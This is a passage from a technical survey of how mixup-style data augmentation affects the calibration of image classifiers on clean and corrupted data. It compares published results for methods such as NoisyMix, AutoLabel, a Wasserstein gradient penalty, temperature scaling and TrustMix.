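With the default values $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, a pair at the average squared distance has a mixing strength of 1. If the squared distance is 20% smaller, the strength is about 5 and most blends are nearly even. If the squared distance is 20% larger, the strength is 0.2 and most blends are almost entirely one image.

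The next table gives ResNet-101's accuracy and its ECE before and after temperature scaling in the experiments by Bouniot and colleagues. MIT-A is the version of MIT they tested.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 94.0%; 4.30% → 0.58% | 74.3%; 14.33% → 1.82% | 65.7%; 4.03% → 1.62% |
| MIT-A | 95.3%; 2.30% → 0.93% | 77.2%; 9.55% → 2.39% | 68.0%; 7.86% → 1.52% |
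| RegMixup | 95.9%; 1.64% → 1.27% | 78.9%; 6.72% → 2.66% | 69.8%; 10.19% → 0.84% |
| Similarity-based mixup | 95.0%; 2.20% → 0.47% | 78.2%; 2.23% → 1.11% | 67.6%; 3.04% → 1.06% |
| Similarity-based RegMixup | 96.0%; 2.36% → 0.93% | 79.6%; 4.32% → 1.54% | 69.1%; 7.19% → 1.06% |

Similarity-based mixup is the only method here with a lower ECE than ordinary training on all three datasets after scaling. MIT-A has a lower ECE after scaling than mixup on all three, but a lower ECE than ordinary training only on Tiny ImageNet. ECE before scaling can be a poor guide to ECE afterwards. On Tiny ImageNet, RegMixup has the highest of the five ECE values before scaling, at 10.19%, and the lowest after it.

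Similarity-based mixing may improve calibration because it softens labels less on average, rather than because it avoids wrong labels. It mixes similar images strongly and other pairs weakly. Similar images more often belong to the same class, and blending two cats leaves the label at 100% cat. Weakening ordinary mixup has much of the same effect on calibration. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, mixup at $\alpha = 0.1$ had an ECE of 3.1%, and similarity-based mixup had 2.7% at its best setting. The difference in accuracy was clearer, with 76.0% for mixup and 78.1% for similarity-based mixup.

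For these ImageNet comparisons, Bouniot and colleagues report ECE only before scaling. ResNet-50 had an ECE of 4.1% without mixing, 1.8% with mixup and 1.5% with similarity-based mixup. A small vision transformer had 9.0%, 5.8% and 3.9%. Similarity-based RegMixup reduced the transformer's ECE to 2.0% and gave the highest accuracy, 75.1% compared with 69.3% without mixing.

### Generated images with matching labels

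Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, replace blended photographs with generated ones. They argue that overlapping two photographs gives images so unlike real ones that calibration learned on them doesn't transfer well. Their method, Calibration-aware Semantic Mixing, generates single objects that look partly like one class and partly like another:

1. Choose two classes and a random noise image.
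2. Give a pretrained diffusion model the noise image and a mixed label, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. Starting from the same noise with different labels produces a series of images with a similar layout, in which a cat gradually turns into a dog.
3. Measure where each generated image lies between the two classes, using the image features of CLIP.
4. Convert this position into a soft label and train the classifier on the generated image with squared error.

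The third step is necessary because the appearance of the images doesn't change evenly with the requested label. An image requested as 60% cat may look entirely like a cat. If $E(\tilde{x})$ is the image's feature vector and $P_i$ and $P_j$ represent the two classes, its position between them is

$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E(\tilde{x}) - P_j)^\top (P_i - P_j)}{\|P_i - P_j\|^2}$$

The label weight for the first class is $\sigma\bigl(s(\lambda_E - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ sets how sharply the label changes. With $s = 10$, an image at position $\lambda_E = 0.7$ gets a label of 88% for the first class and 12% for the second. Luo and colleagues use squared error because, they argue, common losses fit sharper and softer labels unequally.

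They report better calibration than existing methods, but the soft labels come from CLIP, so errors in those labels become errors in the classifier's confidence. The images also cover only one source of uncertainty, resemblance between two classes. A real photograph may be hard to classify because the object is small, partly hidden or badly lit, and a series of images in which a cat turns into a dog doesn't teach a network how confident to be in those cases.

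## Calibration on corrupted data and its trade-off with accuracy

Strong mixing can worsen a network's calibration on clean images while improving it on corrupted ones. Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without mixup at $\alpha = 1$. Mixup raised the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 from 3.34% to 14.03%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10-C from 17.56% to 12.44%.

They found the same reversal on CIFAR-100 and with a second network. Qin, Wang and colleagues (*What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, 2023) also found it on CIFAR-10 with a much wider network, averaging four runs for mixup. The table gives the ECE in per cent, with mixup at $\alpha = 1$ throughout. The last two rows come from Qin and colleagues.

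| Dataset and network | Clean: no mixing | Clean: mixup | Corrupted: no mixing | Corrupted: mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.3 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28x2 | 3.2 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28x2 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 33.6 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
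| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Mixup lowers the ECE on corrupted images in all six rows and raises it on clean images in five.

### Why the effect reverses

When images are corrupted, an ordinary network loses far more accuracy than confidence. Hu and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 falls from 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75.5% on CIFAR-10-C. If all its calibration error is overconfidence, as is typical of ordinary training, its mean confidence falls only from 98.1% to 93.0%.

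Suppose mixing lowered this network's confidence by 12 points on every image without changing its accuracy. Confidence would go from 3 points above accuracy to 9 points below on clean images, and from 18 points above to 6 points above on corrupted images. If confidence exceeds accuracy by $g$, lowering it by $c$ leaves a gap of $|g - c|$, which is smaller than the original gap whenever $c$ is less than $2g$. A reduction of more than 6 points therefore worsens calibration on the clean images, while any reduction of less than 36 points improves it on the corrupted ones.

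The evidence on the direction of the errors mostly supports this explanation. Qin and colleagues describe their mixup network at $\alpha = 1$ as underconfident on clean data. Hu and colleagues don't report the direction, but their figures imply underconfidence on clean images. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, which is 4.4% for mixup on clean CIFAR-10, so at least 9.6 of the 14.0 points must come from underconfidence.

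On CIFAR-10-C, the mixup network's error rate is 20.8%, which is high enough that its whole ECE there could be overconfidence. In that case, its mean confidence would be 91.7%. On clean images, its mean confidence is at most 90.4%, given its accuracy and ECE. A network is unlikely to be more confident on corrupted images than on clean ones, so some of the ECE on CIFAR-10-C is probably underconfidence too.

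The average over CIFAR-10-C may well hide both underconfidence and overconfidence. At severity 1, most networks are nearly as accurate as on clean images, so a mixup network should still be underconfident. At severity 5, its accuracy can fall so far that even its lowered confidence is too high.

### NoisyMix on ImageNet-R and CIFAR-10-C

Erichson and colleagues claim that NoisyMix gives well-calibrated probabilities, and support this with results for ResNet-50 on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. They use the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

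$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If 90% of predictions are in a bin with a gap of 2 points and 10% are in a bin with a gap of 30 points, the ECE is 4.8% and the RMS error is 9.7%.

They also report the area under the response rate accuracy curve. This curve plots the network's accuracy on its most confident predictions as the fraction of images included grows. A large area means the network is accurate and its mistakes tend to have low confidence. Temperature scaling changes the RMS error but would hardly affect the area, which depends on the order of the confidences and not on their size.

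| Training | RMS calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| Mixup | 17.5% | 68.6% |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.8% | 68.8% |
| AugMix | 14.5% | 70.1% |
| CutMix | 13.6% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training | 8.9% | 68.8% |
| Manifold mixup | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| NoisyMix | 3.9% | 74.8% |

NoisyMix is best on both measures. Manifold mixup has a much lower RMS error than mixup but almost the same area, and the two are equally accurate on ImageNet-R, so they seem to differ in how confident they are overall. NoisyMix is also better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or at least more accurate.

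Hu and colleagues' result for NoisyMix looks very different. Their ResNet-18 trained with NoisyMix has an ECE of 20.76% on CIFAR-10-C, worse than the 17.56% of ordinary training. The NoisyMix model misclassifies only 8.5% of the corrupted images, so at least 12 percentage points of its ECE must come from underconfidence.

The choice of metric can't explain the conflict. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, so NoisyMix's ECE on ImageNet-R would be at most 3.9%, and its RMS error on CIFAR-10-C would be at least 20.76%.

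The difficulty of the data is a more likely explanation. NoisyMix is 45.7% accurate on ImageNet-R and about 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10-C, so low confidence is appropriate on ImageNet-R but not on CIFAR-10-C. NoisyMix is already underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, where its ECE is 20.23%. Corrupting the images lowers its accuracy by only about four points, so its underconfidence stays almost the same.

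Mixing strength could also account for much of the gap. Hu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, but with $\alpha = 0.2$ they measured an ECE of only 4.17% on CIFAR-10-C. Weak mixing is common on ImageNet, and if Erichson and colleagues also used it, the two results would be easy to reconcile.

Calibration also depends on the network. With Wide-ResNet-28x2 at $\alpha = 1$, NoisyMix has an ECE of 10.97% on CIFAR-10-C, about half its ECE with ResNet-18 and well below the 17.95% of ordinary training. NoisyMix also has a lower ECE than ordinary training on CIFAR-100-C with both networks. Even with strong mixing, it improves calibration on corrupted images in three of Hu and colleagues' four comparisons, but an ECE between 11% and 25% is still not good.

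### Does stronger mixing buy accuracy?

Hu and colleagues report that the mixing settings that make a network most robust to corruption can also make its calibration much worse. They tested this by training ResNet-18 with four mixing strengths for each method. The table shows results for the weakest and strongest, with accuracy and ECE in per cent.

| Training | α | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | ECE |
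|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.2 | 77.0 | 10.1 | 52.2 | 8.5 |
| Mixup | 1 | 79.2 | 12.6 | 52.8 | 11.7 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.4 | 78.0 | 11.5 | 52.3 | 10.5 |
| Manifold mixup | 2 | 78.7 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 12.7 |
| NoisyMix | 0.2 | 91.5 | 4.2 | 69.0 | 4.1 |
| NoisyMix | 1 | 91.5 | 21.2 | 71.3 | 21.7 |

Stronger mixing raises the ECE in every case, but it often improves accuracy too little to call this a trade-off. For NoisyMix on CIFAR-10-C, it raises the ECE from 4.17% to 21.17% while accuracy stays at about 91.5%.

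On CIFAR-100-C, stronger mixing raises accuracy from 69.04% to 71.26%, but it also raises the ECE from 4.07% to 21.67%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 76.7% to 79.6%. The stronger mixing is the better choice for applications that need only the most likely class, but the accuracy gains may not justify the calibration error for those that use the probabilities.

Hu and colleagues trained one network per setting, all with the same random seed. In Erichson and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, the accuracy of each of the three methods in the table varied by up to 1.2 points across five runs on these benchmarks. The gains of 2.2 points, for mixup on CIFAR-10-C and NoisyMix on CIFAR-100-C, are larger than this, but the other gains are about one point or less and could be chance.

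The ECE doesn't rise evenly with mixing strength. For NoisyMix on CIFAR-10-C, it is 4.2%, 9.3%, 9.2% and 21.2% at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The average share of the larger image in a blend changes much more smoothly, from 90% to 84%, 80% and 75%, so the exact size of each step in ECE is uncertain. But the overall increase of 17 points on both datasets is unlikely to be chance.

Qin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with mixup on clean CIFAR images, but the gain in accuracy was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 increased accuracy by 0.3 points and the ECE from 0.8% to 5.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same change increased accuracy by 0.1 points and the ECE from 1.8% to 5.5%. On ImageNet they found no trade-off, because $\alpha = 0.2$ gave both the best accuracy and the best calibration.

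### A penalty from Wasserstein robust optimisation

To improve calibration without weakening the mixing, Hu and colleagues add a penalty on the gradient of the loss. The penalty comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network for the worst data distribution within some distance of the training data instead of for the training data alone. They measure this distance with the Wasserstein distance $W_p$, which is based on how far one has to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. The worst-case loss is

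$$D_\rho(f) = \sup_{P:\, W_p(P, P_n) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

where $P_n$ is the training distribution and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. Searching over all such distributions is too hard in practice, so they minimise an approximation that Gao and colleagues derived:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\|_*^q\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

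The second term estimates how much the loss can rise when the examples move. Moving an example by a short distance $d$ raises its loss by at most about $d$ times the length of its gradient. If every example may move by up to $\rho$ ($p = \infty$), the average loss can rise by about $\rho$ times the average gradient length. If only the root-mean-square movement is limited to $\rho$ ($p = 2$), the loss rises most when the examples with the longest gradients move furthest. For two examples whose gradients have lengths 1 and 7, the penalty is $4\rho$ with $p = \infty$ and $5\rho$ with $p = 2$.

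Hu and colleagues use this formula with blended examples. For each minibatch, their method applies mixup, manifold mixup or NoisyMix, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the input, and updates the weights to lower both.

With ResNet-18, the penalty lowered the ECE on corrupted images in all six combinations of method and dataset, and corruption accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. For mixup on CIFAR-10-C, the ECE fell from 12.4% to 7.3%. The next table shows NoisyMix with and without the penalty, in per cent.

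| NoisyMix | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 91.5 | 20.8 | 71.6 | 21.9 |
| α = 1, penalty | 91.7 | 7.8 | 71.5 | 13.0 |
| α = 0.6, penalty | 90.1 | 4.5 | 69.9 | 4.9 |
| α = 0.2 | 91.5 | 4.2 | 69.0 | 4.1 |
| α = 0.2, penalty | 91.3 | 2.7 | 69.1 | 5.7 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the penalty cuts the ECE on CIFAR-10-C by more than half. But lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2 without the penalty gives an even lower ECE and nearly the same accuracy. The penalty is more useful on CIFAR-100-C, where it lowers the ECE of strong mixing while preserving its accuracy, though the resulting ECE of 13% is still high.

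The penalty seems to work by making the networks more confident. On clean CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, underconfidence accounts for at least 15.9 points of NoisyMix's ECE without the penalty, while the total ECE with the penalty is 8.5%. The increase in confidence would also explain why the penalty raises the ECE on corrupted images in four of the 24 settings in the study of mixing strength. All four use the weakest mixing tested for their method, where the networks are less underconfident.

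The penalty raises confidence, which is surprising because it is meant to make the loss smoother. One possible reason is that the gradient of the loss is small where the prediction matches the label, even if the logits change quickly, so the penalty might push the network to fit its labels more closely. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the worst-case loss for blended data, but it can't explain the effect because it doesn't concern calibration.

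Changing the weight of the penalty, $\rho$, makes surprisingly little difference. For NoisyMix on CIFAR-10-C, the ECE falls from 20.8% without the penalty to 7.6% at $\rho = 0.0001$, then stays between 7.0% and 7.9% as $\rho$ grows fifty-fold. One would expect such a small penalty to have little effect, so something else about the penalised runs may be lowering the ECE. Running the same program with $\rho = 0$ would be a simple check.

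The size of the improvement is also uncertain when it is measured from a single run. Hu and colleagues trained NoisyMix with $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = 0.0001$ twice, on different graphics processors. The ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 7.6% in one run and 10.7% in the other.

The method slows training because it requires differentiating the loss with respect to the input and then differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights. Hu and colleagues report an average of 0.019 hours (68 seconds) per epoch, or just under four hours for 200 epochs. They give no time for training without the penalty, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

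### AutoLabel

Qin and colleagues change the labels instead of adding a penalty. Their method, AutoLabel, assumes that the right label for an altered image depends on how strongly the image was altered, and learns this label during training:

1. Sort the altered training images into groups by the strength of the alteration. For mixup, they use five groups, from nearly unmixed to nearly even blends.
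2. Start with a label of 100% for the main class in every group.
3. After each epoch, alter held-out images in the same way and measure the network's accuracy, mean confidence and ECE on each group.
4. Lower the label if the network is overconfident on that group, and raise it if the network is underconfident.

If $\tilde{y}$ is the label of the main class, the update is

$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - s \cdot \text{ECE} \cdot \text{sign}(\text{conf} - \text{acc})$$

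where $s$ is a step size. With $s = 0.005$, their value for mixup on CIFAR-10, an ECE of 0.2 changes the label by 0.001 per epoch. The label can't fall below the network's accuracy on the group or rise above 1.

For mixup, the second image's class also gets part of the label, in proportion to its share of the blend. If a blend is 75% cat and 25% dog and the learned label for cat is 60%, dog gets a third as much, 20%, and the remaining 20% is spread over the other classes. If the learned label for cat is 90%, dog gets only the remaining 10%.

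The table gives the ECE in per cent for the Wide-ResNet-28-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 2.6 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Mixup, α = 1, AutoLabel | 0.6 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

AutoLabel nearly eliminates mixup's calibration error on clean images but hardly changes it on corrupted ones, probably because the held-out images are blends of clean photographs. Since the clean ECE falls without making the corrupted ECE worse, mixup's benefit on corrupted data does not require poor calibration on clean data. Accuracy on corrupted images also rises slightly, from 81.1% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 56.9% on CIFAR-100-C.

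AutoLabel helps much more with augmentations that normally keep one-hot labels. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowers the ECE of AugMix from 10.9% to 4.2%, compared with 6.5% for ordinary label smoothing, and raises accuracy from 64.3% to 65.5%. For adversarial training, it lowers the ECE from 13.5% to 6.2%. On ImageNet-C, it lowers the ECE of AugMix only from 4.9% to 4.2%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the much larger training set leaves less to correct, and they found bigger gains when training on only part of ImageNet.

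AutoLabel with AugMix therefore has lower ECE and higher accuracy on CIFAR-100-C than any of the mixup variants in the table above. A user who cares most about well-calibrated probabilities on corrupted images may benefit more from better labels for transformed images than from blending pairs of images.

### Does a temperature fitted on clean images survive corruption?

A single temperature fitted on clean images corrects the confidence on corrupted ones only if both need the same correction. Hu and colleagues don't report the ECE after temperature scaling, but their results allow a rough estimate. This estimate treats each problem as having two classes, gives every image the average confidence, and assumes that all calibration errors on a dataset go in the same direction. The temperature is set so that confidence equals accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

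| Training | Temperature | Confidence on CIFAR-10-C, before and after | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 1.36 | 93% → 87% | 75% |
| NoisyMix, α = 1 | 0.36 | 71% → 92% | 91% |

With ordinary training, the temperature removes only about a third of the gap on corrupted images. With NoisyMix, it removes almost all of the gap, because the network is underconfident by similar amounts on clean and corrupted images. NoisyMix's high ECE may therefore be much easier to correct than it looks, and a temperature fitted on held-out clean images might work as well as the gradient penalty.

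Whether temperature scaling would improve mixup's calibration on corrupted images depends on its mean confidence on them, which is unknown. Calibrating mixup on clean images would take a temperature of about 0.48, which raises confidence on all images. If the mean confidence on CIFAR-10-C is 67%, the lowest value the ECE allows, scaling raises it to 81%, close to the accuracy of 79%. If it is 75%, scaling raises it to 91%, and the network becomes more overconfident than it was underconfident before. In that case, repairing mixup's calibration on clean images could undo its advantage on corrupted ones. Settling this requires measuring the ECE on CIFAR-10-C before and after scaling.

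Researchers generally expect temperature scaling to fail under distribution shift. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, write that it is not robust to shifted data, and Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, write that corrections made after training perform poorly under shift. Both groups cite earlier work for this, the second a comparison from 2019. Neither claim is specifically about networks trained with strong mixing, whose calibration errors on clean images go in the opposite direction.

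Ni and colleagues' own method, MaC-Cal, begins after ordinary training, which may include mixup. They freeze the layers that produce the features and train a new two-layer classifier on top. In each epoch, they switch off a randomly chosen share of the new classifier's connections. The share starts at one half and changes with the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training set. They aim to correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, and they report that the method remains robust when images are corrupted.

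Another approach is to let the correction depend on the image. Density-aware calibration, a 2023 method, raises the temperature for images whose features lie in regions where training examples are rare. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use a similar signal to move predictions towards a cautious fallback. Despite its name, TrustMix doesn't blend training images and needs no retraining of the original network. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, relative to their normal spread, and calls this distance $D(x)$. The trust in the network is

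$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g(D(x))}}$$

where $g$ is a small neural network that can only rise as the distance grows. Trust therefore never increases with distance and falls to zero for extremely unusual images.

For classification, TrustMix gives each logit a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. As trust falls, these move from the network's own logits towards the mean and variance of its logits over the training set. The final probabilities are the softmax of

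$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi^2\sigma^2/8}}$$

so a larger variance lowers confidence. With two classes and mean logits of 4 and 0, confidence is 98% if the variance is zero and 77% if both logits have a variance of 8.

TrustMix uses held-out examples from the original distribution to learn how quickly to reduce trust, so the user doesn't need corrupted images. Ziomek and colleagues report better calibration under distribution shift for image classifiers, without a large loss on ordinary data. But clean held-out images cover only a limited range of distances from the training data. For severe corruptions, the correction depends on how the learned function behaves beyond that range, and on whether the corrupted images that the network gets wrong lie further away.
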